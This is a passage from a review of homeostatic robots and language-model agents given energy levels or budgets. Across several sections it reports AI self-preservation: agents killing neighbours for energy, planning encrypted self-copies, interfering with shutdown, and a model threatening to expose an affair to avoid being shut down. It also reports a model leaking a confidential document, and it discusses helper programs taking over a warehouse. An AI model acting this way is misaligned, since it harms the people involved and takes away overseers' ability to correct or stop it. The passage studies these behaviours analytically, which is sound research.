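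Guerrero-Rosado, Amil and colleagues (2025), in *Biomimetic self-regulation in intrinsically motivated robots*, extended the approach to an agent modeled on desert lizards, with needs for warmth, energy, water, security and mating. They also compared it with a control agent that couldn't sense its internal state, which most experiments on simulated agents don't do. The sensing agent kept its variables closer to their targets and divided its attention more fairly among them.

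Lewis and Cañamero found in *Hedonic Quality or Reward?* (2016) that a robot that had to survive in its environment managed its needs better when it had a form of pleasure, even one unrelated to satisfying those needs. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, this kind of added reward shifts the internal level at which the agent settles and leads it to overeat. The two results are compatible if the robot without pleasure left its resources too early, because pleasure would then have kept it there longer and given it a larger reserve.

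### Survival as a constraint

A constraint can replace the fixed 20 percent with a limit that depends on the situation. Magnus Egerstedt and colleagues argued in *Robot Ecology* (2018) that a robot meant to work unattended for long periods should treat survival as a constraint and pursue its task within it. For the warehouse robot, the constraint could be

E − 5 − d/20 ≥ 0

where E is the charge in percent, d is the distance to the charger in meters and 5 is a reserve. At 100 meters the robot has to turn back with 10 percent left, and at 400 meters with 25 percent. A program checks every command before it reaches the motors. If a command would break the constraint, the program replaces it with the closest one that wouldn't. No number of parcels can outweigh the constraint, but it is only as good as the model behind it. If a blocked aisle doubles the distance to the charger, a robot that calculates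 d from an old map will still run flat.

The humanoid Musashi limits its heat in a similar way. Its motors pull on cables that act as muscles, and the critical temperature is in the motor's core. In *Estimation and Control of Motor Core Temperature with Online Learning of Thermal Model Parameters*, Kawaharazuka, Hiraoka and colleagues (2020) gave the robot a thermal model that estimates this temperature and keeps adjusting its parameters during use. A limiter then caps the tension in each muscle. When they sent the left arm a series of random positions that kept the muscles under high tension, the estimated core temperature of the three hottest muscles stayed around 80 °C, and the arm kept moving.

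This works for an arm because an arm that pulls with less force is only late or out of position. Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, point out that a legged robot needs torque from its motors to keep its balance. If a limiter cut the power to a hot knee mid-step, the robot could fall.

### Heat as part of the reward

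Walking robots can instead learn to move in ways that produce less heat. Müller, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *Olaf*, built an 89-centimeter-tall walking version of the snowman from Disney's *Frozen*. It has a heavy head on a slim neck, and its costume traps heat from the small motors in the neck. Qian and colleagues worked with the Unitree A1, a dog-sized four-legged robot. Wan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance*, used the same model in a follow-up. All three groups compared robots trained with and without a heat term in their reward.

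| Experiment | Task | Without the heat term | With the heat term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | Look up and turn the head slowly | Neck motor at 100 °C within 40 seconds | Neck motor at 77.3 °C after an hour |
| Qian and colleagues | Carry 3 kg over flat ground at 1 m/s | Knee motor overheats after about 7 minutes | Walks for more than 26 minutes, with all motors below 60 °C |
| Wan and colleagues | Carry 3 kg along a 650-meter outdoor path | Motor overheats after about 5 minutes, less than halfway | Finishes in about 13 minutes, with all motors below 50 °C |

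Müller and colleagues started from a constraint, that the temperature T must stay below 80 °C. A motor's temperature changes slowly, so a single movement hardly affects it, and a penalty for being hot would tell the robot little about which movements to avoid. They therefore turned the limit on temperature into a limit on how fast it may rise:

Ṫ ≤ 0.312 × (80 − T)

where Ṫ is the rise in degrees per second. Control engineers call this kind of condition a control barrier function. At 70 °C the motor may heat up by 3.1 degrees per second, at 79 °C by only 0.3, and at 80 °C not at all. At 85 °C it has to cool by 1.56 degrees per second, which is exactly how fast the thermal model predicts it will cool with no load. Müller and colleagues chose the factor 0.312 for this reason, so that the condition never demands the impossible at the temperatures the program considers.

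The researchers then replaced the hard constraint with a penalty, which subtracts from the reward twice the amount by which the motor's heating exceeds the permitted rate. If the neck is at 79 °C and heating up by 1 degree per second, the penalty is 1.4 points. Holding a neck joint 8 degrees away from the position the animators wanted lowers the reward by only about 0.8 points when the robot is standing, so the robot earns more by letting its head sink a little if that stops the heating. The trained robot did something similar near the limit, moving its head toward the horizontal, which took more torque at first but less afterward. After an hour, its joints were off by an average of 8 degrees.

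The robot also used less torque when its neck was still cool, because it had learned to move in a way that generally needs less torque. It wasn't responding to differences in temperature below 70 °C, since the program reports all of those temperatures as 70 °C.

Qian and colleagues used the same kind of penalty with a limit of 60 °C. They trained the robot in simulated runs of 20 seconds, too short for a motor to heat up much, so they started some runs with motors as hot as 70 °C. This avoids a problem seen in Grimbly and colleagues' foraging agents, which learned little about dangerous internal states because they stayed away from them. The network received motor temperatures from the thermal model during training and from sensors on the real robot.

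In simulations with a heavy load on one side, the heat-trained robot took quicker steps, bent its joints through smaller angles and held its body higher than the other version. With the body higher, the same joint torque pushes harder against the ground, much as standing with straight legs takes less effort than crouching. The heat-trained robot therefore stayed cooler because it needed less current to carry the same load.

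Wan and colleagues used a different heat term. Their description implies that each motor contributes

−1000 × Ṫ × e^(−0.35(60 − T))

to the reward, although the printed formula gives all temperatures below 60 °C the same weight. One degree of heating at 50 °C then costs about a thirty-third of what it costs at 60 °C, and cooling earns points. They don't present this as homeostatic reinforcement learning, but mathematically it is the rate at which a drive falls, where the drive is e^(−0.35(60 − T))/0.35, summed over the motors and multiplied by 1000. It differs from Keramati and Gutkin's drive in having no set point. The cooler the motor, the lower the drive, so only the rewards for walking give the robot a reason to move.

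In *Synthesising integrated robot behaviour through reinforcement learning for homeostasis* (2024), Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi deliberately applied homeostatic reinforcement learning to a real robot. The robot's network received readings from inside its body and was rewarded for keeping them in balance. Yoshida's report to a Japanese research funder, *Development of the adaptive agent for homeostasis* (2024), describes this as the first time that behavior had emerged from homeostasis on a real robot. That description is fair if it refers to learning with deep networks, but robots such as CogSis had already regulated themselves by other means. In their 2025 review, Yoshida and colleagues cite the robot as evidence that the framework is robust enough for real-world systems. The robot is evidence that the method can run on real hardware, but showing that a homeostatic reward is better than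 an ordinary reward with a heat penalty would require training the same robot with both.

### Caution and neglect

A robot can keep its motors cool by walking efficiently or by not walking. Both may produce equally good temperature readings, so researchers also have to measure how much of the task the robot completes. Wan and colleagues measured this in more detail than the others.

The researchers suspected that a single network trained both to walk and to stay cool would be too cautious. To test this, they trained one on nearly flat ground with their own heat term. The robot responded slowly to commands even when its motors were at 30 °C and it had no reason to limit heat. In the outdoor test, it lost its balance going down stairs. When they trained the network on difficult terrain instead, the robot ended up standing still, like the warehouse robot that never leaves its charger, because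 the heat term always favors cooler motors.

They split the job between two networks. They trained the first to walk on all kinds of terrain without any information about heat, then froze it. The second received the motor temperatures and learned to add corrections to the first network's commands, with a penalty for large corrections. At 30 °C, the robot walked almost exactly as it did with the first network alone. With its motors starting at 50 °C, it took about 7.1 seconds to cross a simulated staircase or slope, compared with 6.7 for the first network alone. This small delay is useful because the robot avoids some heat.

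At 58 °C, the robot overheated in about 70 percent of trials with the first network alone and in less than 10 percent with the corrections. But with the corrections it now wandered off its path in about 70 percent of trials on the stairs and 45 percent on the slopes, because it turned away when its temperature rose quickly. On the stairs, it mostly protected its motors by not crossing, although Wan and colleagues take the results as evidence that it can cross the terrain at safe temperatures. The successful outdoor walk doesn't test this, because the motors stayed below 50 °C and the robot never had to choose between protecting them and staying on its path.

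Turning away could still be sensible if the robot cooled down and then came back. AlphaGalileo's *A Life-Inspired Framework for More Autonomous and Adaptive AI*, a 2026 press release about research on agents with internal states, gives the example of a planetary rover that suspends an operation when its battery or temperature reaches an unsafe level, because it has to stay functional to complete its mission. The pause may be short, since an unloaded motor in the thermal model of Olaf's neck would cool from 80 °C to 70 °C in about 9 seconds. To distinguish caution from neglect, a trial would have to continue until the robot had cooled down and either returned to its path or stayed away.

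### Dangers that nobody planned for

All of these robots regulate at least one internal variable, and some found solutions that their designers hadn't specified, such as Olaf lowering its head and the A1 raising its body. But the designers had foreseen the danger of overheating. They had measured and modeled how the motors heat up, chosen a limit and put a penalty in the reward. The tests also stayed close to the training conditions. For example, Qian and colleagues trained their robot with loads of up to 4 kilograms and tested it with 3.

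The robots did less well with problems their designers had not planned for. In at least one of the short CogSis runs, the robot got stuck in a corner and failed. The A1 that managed its heat well for 26 minutes stopped because its battery was empty. Its network received no battery reading and its reward didn't depend on charge, so it could not detect the problem and had no incentive to solve it. The robot had learned to protect only its motors, whereas an animal-like urge to preserve itself would have covered both heat and charge.

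These robots did learn to avoid one kind of terminal state. Olaf's simulated runs ended when its head, torso, arms or upper legs touched the ground, and it earned a large bonus for every step before that. Qian and colleagues instead used a large penalty for termination. Both methods lower the robot's total reward when a run ends early. Olaf learned to avoid falling this way, but overheating only reduced its reward and did not end the run, even though it could destroy a motor on the real robot.

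Ashby's homeostat passed a harder test in one respect, because Ashby hadn't planned for the glass fiber it adapted to. Musashi comes closest among the robots, because its thermal model keeps learning and could adjust to a motor that started to run hotter. CogSis could in principle have learned new lamp colors while running, but Stovold and colleagues switched off learning during their tests to keep the comparison fair. With learning on, they could have swapped the lamps halfway through a run and measured whether the robot found the charger again before its charge ran out. A similar test for a walking robot would be to block the cooling of one leg or make one temperature sensor read too low.

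No robot in these experiments had the chance to resist being switched off. A person steers Olaf by remote control, and its network receives the commands as targets to follow, with no information about the operator or the power switch. When the neck motor reached 100 °C in the test without the heat term, Müller and colleagues stopped the robot to save the motor.

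## Language-model agents given an energy level or a budget

The robots that learned to keep their motors cool did so because heat lowered their reward during training. Researchers can instead describe a need to a language model in words. An ordinary program keeps a number called "energy", lowers it with every action, and writes the value into the text that the model reads before choosing its next action.

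The model has finished training before the agent is given an energy level or budget, so changes in that number don't change the model. When the agent "dies", the program stops calling the model for that agent's moves. The number therefore has only two of the four roles an internal variable can play: the agent observes it, and it determines when the agent's run ends. No reward depends on it. If such an agent protects its energy, the reason must come from the prompt or from what the model learned earlier, largely by predicting text that people wrote.

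### The Sugarscape experiment

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) adapted Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple agents compete for food on a grid. The grid was 30 by 30 squares, and each agent saw only the squares around it. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying put or sending a message used 1, and reproducing used 150. Stepping onto a square with food added 50. An agent could give energy to a neighbor, or kill the neighbor and take its energy. An agent that ran out of energy died and disappeared from the grid. At each step, the model received the agent's state and its notes from the last three steps, then wrote a summary and its "thoughts and feelings", followed by an action and new notes.

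The prompt gave the agents no goal, not even survival, but it stated that an agent without energy would die and listed each agent's descendants and its age in "steps survived".

The models gathered food when it was available, often far more than they needed. GPT-4.1 reached nearly 3,000 units of energy in 200 steps, although walking that long uses only 400. In larger populations, GPT-4.1-mini's agents mostly stopped moving once they had plenty of energy and could no longer reproduce, while GPT-4o's agents kept exploring.

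The best-known result comes from trials with two agents and no food. The agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each, enough to last about 20 time steps if they didn't move. Killing the other agent at the start could roughly double that time, but the killer would still starve. The agents couldn't see the whole grid, so they didn't know there was no food, and in many trials they searched for it together until both died. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 percent of trials. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked, and it shared its energy in 83.3 percent of trials.

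Masumori and Ikegami then repeated the trials with the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" added to the prompt, and GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 percent.

In a third experiment, the agents' task was to go north and collect a treasure within 20 steps. The path was safe in one version but crossed a poison zone in the other, and the prompt warned the agents that they would "die soon" if they stepped on it. Compliance fell from 100 percent to 33.3 percent for three models and stayed at 100 percent for three others.

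The paper gives percentages without the number of trials, but the spread of the results reveals it. GPT-4.1-mini shared in 16.7 percent of the game trials, with an average of 2.83 shares per trial and a standard deviation of 6.94. One trial with 17 shares and five with none would produce exactly these figures. The other results also fit six trials per condition, so they can be written as counts out of six:

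| Model | Attacked | Attacked, told it was a game | Shared | Shared, told it was a game | Complied, safe route | Complied, poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
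| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

(The paper's text has Gemini 2.5 Flash the other way round, attacking only when told it was a game.)

With so few trials, GPT-4o's drop from five attacks to one is weak evidence at best. If the extra sentence had no effect, six attacks in twelve trials would still split at least this unevenly about 8 percent of the time. The evidence for an effect of the poison is stronger, because three models each fell from six to two. The claim that larger models are more aggressive has little support, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

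### Instinct, imitation or a game

Masumori and Ikegami call the two-agent results the first empirical evidence of "genuine survival instincts" in language models. They trace the instinct to human writing, which is full of reasoning about how to stay alive. Someone who thinks the models imitate characters in stories would agree that the behavior comes from human writing. The two views differ on whether the model has a lasting preference for its agent's survival or only writes what a starving character would probably do next.

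A lasting preference should survive a change of description, but the models' preference for attacking mostly didn't. Across all eight models, adding the sentence about a game cut the number of trials with an attack from 11 of 48 to 4, and trials with sharing rose from 6 to 11. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's aggression without the sentence was genuine and not just strategic play. The drop does count against the simplest version of the game explanation, because if GPT-4o had already taken the prompt for a game, telling it so should have changed little. But the drop also counts against an instinct, because the reward formula fixes what a homeostatic agent prefers, however its surroundings are described.

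Imitation easily explains the drop, since stories about starvation tend to go differently from accounts of games. GPT-4o's messages to its victims also read like dialogue: "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." But this explanation is weak because it could have explained almost any result, including the opposite one.

It's also unclear whose survival the instinct would protect, since an agent's death had no effect on the model. The same model apparently wrote both agents' moves, so when a GPT-4o agent killed its neighbor, GPT-4o was controlling both of them.

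The treasure experiment also may not show whether agents that turned back valued survival itself or only needed to survive to get the treasure. Agents that obeyed moved an average of 6 or 7 squares north through the poison, compared with up to 14 on the safe route, so they seem to have died before they reached the treasure. If so, turning back made an agent no less likely to complete the task, and an agent that cared only about the treasure might also turn back, with survival as an instrumental goal. A researcher could separate the two motives by making the poison take effect only after the agent has collected the treasure.

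Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of its two-agent trials but walked into the poison every time. If it had any consistent preferences, it put its own survival above its neighbor's but below its instructions, which is a weaker kind of self-preservation than the word "instinct" suggests.

A better test of whether the models are imitating stories about survival would keep the rules and change the vocabulary. Masumori and Ikegami tried milder words than "attack and kill" and saw similar behavior, but their agents still "died". A researcher could call energy a counter, say that the run stops when the counter reaches zero, and drop the request for feelings. If the models still took energy from each other, imitation would be a less convincing explanation.

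Later experiments have mostly kept the language of life and death. In the grid world described in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), the agents, all run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, get no hints about strategy, cooperation or survival, but they still die when their food runs out. In *TerraLingua* (2026), the program shows agents how much energy and lifetime they have left. In one recorded exchange, which could easily be a story about neighbors, an agent took energy from another, and the second took some back "in self-defense". The first agent then started a log of the "mutual energy theft" and withdrew from the conflict.

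*Survive at All Costs* (2026) looks for evidence inside the model. In its case study, an agent did its work properly under normal conditions but misbehaved when it learned that the company would dismiss it after a run of losses. The researchers link the misbehavior to a *persona vector*, a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a character trait, here self-preservation. They suggest the vector could help detect and reduce such behavior. The link to the vector is more direct evidence than behavior alone, but it doesn't rule out imitation, because a model playing a frightened employee presumably also has to represent the employee's fear.

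### Paying for every token

In most of these simulations, thinking is free. Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026), in *The Energy Society*, charged their agents for it. An agent paid energy for each token it produced, a token being a short piece of text such as a word or part of one. The cost of a call to the model was

C = 0.015 × T × √S

where T is the number of tokens and S the size of the model in billions of parameters. A thousand tokens therefore cost 30 units for a model of size 4 and 45 units for one of size 9. Agents earned 200, 500 or 800 units by answering easy, medium or hard exam questions. An agent with no energy left was deactivated until another agent donated some. Five small open models lived together for 30 rounds, and the researchers ran each version of the experiment five times.

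These prompts did tell the agents to survive, and also to maximize either their own energy or the total energy of all agents. Agents told to maximize their own energy never donated any. When the goal was the group's energy, nearly all of the group's donations went to the two largest models. Gemma4-E4B used 29 percent of its actions for donations and ran out of energy in two of the five runs, which had never happened when it was maximizing its own energy. One sentence in the prompt was enough to make an agent risk deactivation, although deactivation is less serious than death if others can reverse it.

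The donations didn't help the group. The two largest models earned less than half a unit of energy for each unit they spent, so the group lost energy by reviving them. No agent in the cooperative runs earned more than it spent.

The models knew how much energy each token used, but changing that amount had little effect on how much they wrote when working for themselves. In one version of the experiment, Hansen and colleagues removed the factor for model size, which cut the energy per token to a third for the largest model, Qwen3.5-9B, and to half for the smallest three. Dividing the energy an agent used per round by the energy per token gives the approximate number of tokens it wrote. Qwen3.5-9B wrote about 10,000 tokens per round at the higher rate and about 10,200 at the lower one. The other four models also changed by less than 6 percent. Qwen3.5-9B lasted an average of 5.2 rounds at the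 higher rate and all 30 at the lower one.

The agents did adjust their choices. The two largest models skipped 10 and 14 percent of their rounds at the high price and none at the low price. Agents also used their record of past rounds to judge risk. When competing agents lacked that record, the share of hard questions among those they attempted rose from 38 to 57 percent. So the models could use information about energy to compare options, but they didn't shorten their reasoning to save energy, perhaps because models this small have little control over how long they reason.

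Pressure to survive led to little open hostility. When Hansen and colleagues let agents spend 10 units to make a question worthless for everyone, only one model did so, four times in total. Agents that chose the same question had to split the reward, and competing agents were more likely to mislead each other covertly, by recommending the same question to several others while planning to avoid it themselves.

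### Living on real money

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) gave six agents a budget in dollars and access to the internet, social media and payment services, but assigned them no tasks. The agents ran on four different models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Every call to a model cost money, and an empty budget counted as death.

Agents started with a fixed balance of $600, and none earned enough to keep going. The researchers then kept them running with $15 a day. Early on, one agent spent most of its daily budget on waking up every five minutes and going back to sleep, until the researchers lengthened the interval. After about 85 days, it sold a collection of its essays to a stranger for $5.

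Masumori and colleagues attribute the shortfall partly to phone verification and other barriers that keep software from opening accounts online. They also observe that a model that is good at solving problems it is given is much worse at finding the problems it would need to solve to survive. Their agents tried to meet their need but had no workable plan for earning money, whereas the small models in *The Energy Society* failed because they were wordy.

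It's unclear how much of the effort came from the models themselves. The researchers built the agents on software that included an instruction not to pursue "self-preservation, replication, resource acquisition, or power-seeking". In late April, they removed this instruction and told the agents that they were artificial life living in the real world. The amount of activity the agents started on their own then rose steeply. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the agents' own tendencies from that of the new description. The agents could also read about the project, and sometimes discussed it.

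The agents did design something like a survival plan. If one agent's host computer died, the others would have to confirm the death by consensus before an encrypted copy of the agent could move elsewhere. This is closer to termination avoidance than anything in the Sugarscape trials, because the agents were preparing for a death that hadn't happened yet, but it is not shutdown resistance. By mid-June, Masumori and colleagues had not seen the agents seize resources, escalate conflicts harmfully or try to escape their containment. The researchers could halt any agent at any time, and they present the absence of these behaviors as an observation from a closely supervised setting, not a guarantee of safety.

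### A robot that couldn't dock

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put language models in charge of a robot with a real battery. The model chose actions such as driving, taking a photo or docking at the charger, and the robot's software carried them out. The main experiment in *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could do errands in an office. The best model completed 40 percent of the tasks, compared with 95 percent for people who steered the same robot.

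An incident during early development received more attention than the results. The charging dock failed while the battery was low, and the program kept prompting Claude Sonnet 3.5 to dock. At first the model responded sensibly, reporting a battery level of 19 percent and a failed docking attempt and recommending that a person check the dock. After about 20 more attempts, it wrote that the system had "achieved consciousness and chosen chaos". It also quoted the murderous computer from the film *2001*, diagnosed the robot with docking anxiety, and wrote a musical about the charger.

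None of this text could charge the battery, so writing it wasn't regulation. It reads as parody, with borrowed lines and invented reviews, which fits imitation much better than fear. The model's earlier answers were also part of its input each time, and it numbered its "loops", so each answer gave it a pattern to continue and escalate. Sharrock and colleagues could not reproduce the episode with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt, but its output got no more extreme than that.

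The incident led the researchers to test whether a low battery could push a model into misconduct. They made the model believe that its charger was broken and offered to repair the charger in exchange for confidential information from a laptop in the office. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture of the screen, possibly without understanding that the document was confidential. GPT-5 refused to share the picture but described where to find the laptop. Sharrock and colleagues didn't run the same test with a full battery, so they can't show that the low battery affected the models' responses.

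### Holding a number steady

All of these tests mix survival with other tasks. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested regulation alone, which is close to one of Candia-Rivera's requirements, that an agent with interoception keep its internal variables in range when something disturbs them. Every run lasted 100 steps whatever happened, so the agent could not die.

In the simplest task, a variable had a target of 100 and changed at each step by a random whole number between −5 and 3, so it fell by 1 per step on average. The model could add any amount but could not subtract. It read its past actions and rewards in words. It got 1 point for each unit it added and, when the variable was more than 10 units from the target, lost 10 points for each unit of distance. The researchers ran the task ten times with Claude 3.5 Haiku and ten times with GPT-4o mini. Both models mostly kept the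 variable close to its target, and when it was too high, they waited for it to fall.

With two independent variables, regulation often started well and then failed. In one run, GPT-4o mini began adding larger and larger amounts to the second variable (15, 20, 25 and so on, up to 325). By step 100, this variable was 10,978 units above its target, while the first was 3 units above. At step 99, the model earned 325 points for the amount it added and lost 109,840 for the excess.

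Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare such failures to runaway optimizers, programs that push one quantity up without limit. They suggest several explanations. Training might have taught the models to maximize whenever they are unsure, or to add up goals so that success at one makes up for failure at another. Long repetitive tasks might also push a model's internal activity into an abnormal state. Or the models might imitate their own recent actions instead of responding to the current state.

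Self-imitation seems the most likely explanation for the run with 325 units. A model trying to maximize consumption could have added a million units at once, because the task had no upper limit. Adding five more than last time looks more like continuing a number sequence. Self-imitation would also explain how the same model could regulate the first variable properly while the second grew out of control. Other runs fit this explanation less well. In one, GPT-4o mini increased its additions to the second variable and then reduced them, but it kept adding when it should have waited.

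Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't report how often the failures occurred, and some runs had none. They tested two small models that newer ones have since surpassed. The failures began long before the models had filled their context windows, the amount of text they can read at once, so running out of context doesn't explain them. To test self-imitation directly, a researcher could give the model only the current readings and hide its past actions. Pihlakas and Kuriakose say their tasks are simple enough to solve without the history, so if a model failed only when it could see its past actions, that would be evidence of self-imitation.

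The simulated four-legged animal in the nutrition model kept two nutrients in balance with no description of its task, because every error had reduced its reward during training. GPT-4o mini, by contrast, was given the targets and penalties in plain words and could evidently use them for a while, but nothing in its training had tied those penalties to its behavior over a hundred steps.

### Resisting shutdown without a need

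Shutdown resistance, in which an agent stops people from switching it off, is tested separately from the experiments with energy and money. These tests usually leave out internal variables and give the model an unfinished task. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), Schlatter and colleagues at the nonprofit Palisade Research had models solve a series of math problems and warned them partway through that continuing would trigger a shutdown. Some models interfered with the shutdown in most runs, and a few still did so when explicitly told to allow it. Others hardly ever interfered, and the wording and position of the instruction made a large difference.

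Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* moved the test to a robot dog told to patrol a room. When the model controlling the dog saw a person press the shutdown button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown. Telling it to allow shutdown made this less common but didn't eliminate it in simulated trials.

These models had no energy level to protect, so shutdown resistance doesn't require a need of that kind. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning on Palisade's task and found that the model was making a misguided attempt to finish what it treated as its main task. The resistance disappeared when the prompt made clear that allowing shutdown took priority.

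*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that, in the same investigation, resistance also disappeared in three leading models when the researchers explained that they were being shut down so that a more capable system could replace them. This explanation should have increased resistance in an agent that valued its own survival, but it could have satisfied one that only wanted the work done.

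However, Thorstad also reports that Grok 4 kept resisting shutdown in most runs after it was given a clearer instruction, which almost eliminated resistance in two other models. Confusion about priorities may therefore not always be the whole explanation. He also describes a test in which Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor canceled the shutdown. A researcher could easily add an energy level to such tests by giving a model the same task and shutdown warning with its energy at 5 percent and at 95 percent, and measuring whether its behavior changed.

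Models can also act to protect their goals, which is different from staying switched on. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, Højmark and Newman (2026) found that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions might change later models through training. In some cases, it considered that misbehaving now could make later misbehavior more likely, and took this into account when choosing what to do.

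GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, but Højmark and Newman warn that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. A model that reasons this way could still accept being switched off if it expected its successors to share its goals. A model could also resist shutdown without caring what later models do. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that GLM-5.3's reasoning grew out of reward-seeking during reinforcement learning, as the model learned to think about how its trainers would score its actions.

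## Arguments over whether machines with needs would be safer

Some language models have interfered with their own shutdown while they had unfinished tasks, even though they had no needs. Some researchers think machines would be safer with needs, because an agent can satisfy a need and then stop. Others hope that a machine that can be harmed would learn to care about people, who can also be harmed. Critics expect such a machine to put itself first, and one school of cognitive science denies that today's machines have needs at all.

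### Goals with an "enough"

Roland Pihlakas, who also co-wrote the BioBlue study, argues in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* that much of the danger in AI comes from goals without an upper limit. He proposes giving an agent several goals, each with a target, and the reward

r = −Σ wᵢ(targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²

where wᵢ is the weight of goal i. Suppose a robot makes paperclips. If it earns a point per clip, the millionth clip is worth as much as the first, and it never has a reason to stop. With a target of 100 and a weight of 1, ten clips too many cost it 100 points, exactly as much as ten too few.

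Squaring the gaps also discourages the agent from neglecting one goal for another. Suppose the warehouse robot is 8 units short of charge and its motor is 8 units too hot, and it has time to correct 8 units in total. If it spends all its time charging, the penalty is 0 + 64 = 64. If it divides its time equally, the penalty is 16 + 16 = 32. A plain sum of the gaps would be 8 either way.

Pihlakas expects such an agent to stay idle once it has reached its targets, which would limit the damage from a badly chosen target. He also expects it to accept interruption, partly because an agent that assumes its targets may change gains little from planning far ahead. He would add goals such as being agreeable and not harming the operators, to serve as a partial off switch.

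These added goals seem to provide much of the safety, since an agent that puts enough weight on not harming its operators would be safer whatever its other goals were. Without them, the preference rule for death still applies, so the agent's response to a permanent shutdown depends on how the designer counts the end of a run. An agent also may not keep to a target that has been described to it. In BioBlue, language models kept adding to a variable that was already far too high.

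Pihlakas himself lists further problems, including needs that the agent can't satisfy. If a worn battery never gets closer than 9 units to its target, the robot earns 19 points for narrowing the gap from 10 to 9, but only 1 point for closing a gap of 1 in its motor temperature. It will therefore keep returning to the charger and put off smaller problems. He thinks an agent has to be able to give up on such a need, but he leaves open how it should decide.

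### Safeguards against a future shortage

A more serious objection is that an agent at its set point may still act to make sure it stays there. Suppose the robot's reward is r = −D, where D is its drive, and γ = 0.99. Its battery is at the set point, but at each step there is a 1 percent chance of a shortage, perhaps because another robot is using the charger. A shortage raises D to 10 for one step. The expected loss is then 0.1 per step, for a discounted total of 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. If the robot could cut the risk to 0.1 percent, for example by hoarding spare batteries, the total would fall to 1. Hoarding would therefore raise the robot's expected return if the effort reduced its discounted reward by less than 9, even though its battery is already at the set point.

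Pihlakas acknowledges that building guarantees against future risks, like accumulating money, can be an unbounded goal. He answers that such goals have diminishing returns, as they do in the example, where a second tenfold cut in the risk would save the robot only 0.9 points and a third only 0.09. All possible safeguards together can't save it more than 10. By contrast, a robot that earned a point per parcel would gain 100 points by going from one parcel per step to two, 200 more by going from two to four, and so on without limit. The stakes are therefore bounded for the robot with needs, but it stops adding safeguards only when the next one would take away more points than it saves, even if its needs are already satisfied.

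The size of the bound depends on choices, such as the discount factor γ, that the designer may have made for other reasons. With γ = 0.9999, the robot loses 1,000 points from the same risk, and the first safeguard is worth 900. With γ = 0.9, that safeguard is worth 0.9 points. A designer could discourage hoarding by making the robot shortsighted, but it would also prepare less for a cold night or a long trip.

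The value of a safeguard also depends on the form of the reward. Under Keramati and Gutkin's difference form, the drive over a long run has a weight of only 1 − γ, so the first safeguard is worth 0.09 points instead of 9. If the robot loses a fixed number of points for the effort of hoarding, the benefit of hoarding becomes a hundred times smaller relative to that penalty. However, designers often scale up the reward to speed learning, and multiplying it by 100, as in the nutrition model, would bring the safeguard's value back to 9 points.

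A designer could also give the robot a tolerance range, so that its drive is zero anywhere between 40 and 80 percent charge. This would stop it from constantly topping up its battery, but not from hoarding, because the shortage it hoards against lies outside the range. To stop the hoarding, the designer would have to apply the tolerance to the risk itself, for instance by having the robot ignore any danger with a probability of 1 percent or less per step. But small risks add up, and a robot that ignored a 1 percent risk per step would have a 63 percent chance of at least one shortage within 100 steps.

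Penalizing effort works better. If the robot loses 0.5 points for each tenfold cut in the risk, it makes the first two cuts and stops. Pihlakas wants a similar limit on safety measures, since an agent that had to be completely certain it was harmless might use all its resources on checking.

Readers of his proposal have doubted that such limits would hold for agents far above human level. One reason is that a more capable agent needs less effort to add each safeguard. The effect is modest in the example, where cutting the effort penalty per safeguard from 0.5 to 0.05 points leads the robot to add three safeguards instead of two. Another reason is that an agent penalized for its own effort could write a helper program that has no such penalty. After two safeguards, the robot's remaining expected loss is 0.1 points, so it would gain by launching any helper whose launch carried a smaller penalty.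 Copying a program might well take little enough effort, and the helper would then keep working on the last 0.1 points with no effort penalty to make it stop.

The agent's other goals would count against a helper taking over the warehouse only if the designer included goals that the takeover would disturb. The bound limits only the agent's gain, so the agent may do a great deal of harm for 0.1 points if the harm doesn't affect its reward. Homeostatic goals are therefore likely to be an improvement in a machine with limited means. In a very capable machine, safety depends more on which goals are included than on each goal having a level that counts as enough.

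### Vulnerability as a reason to care

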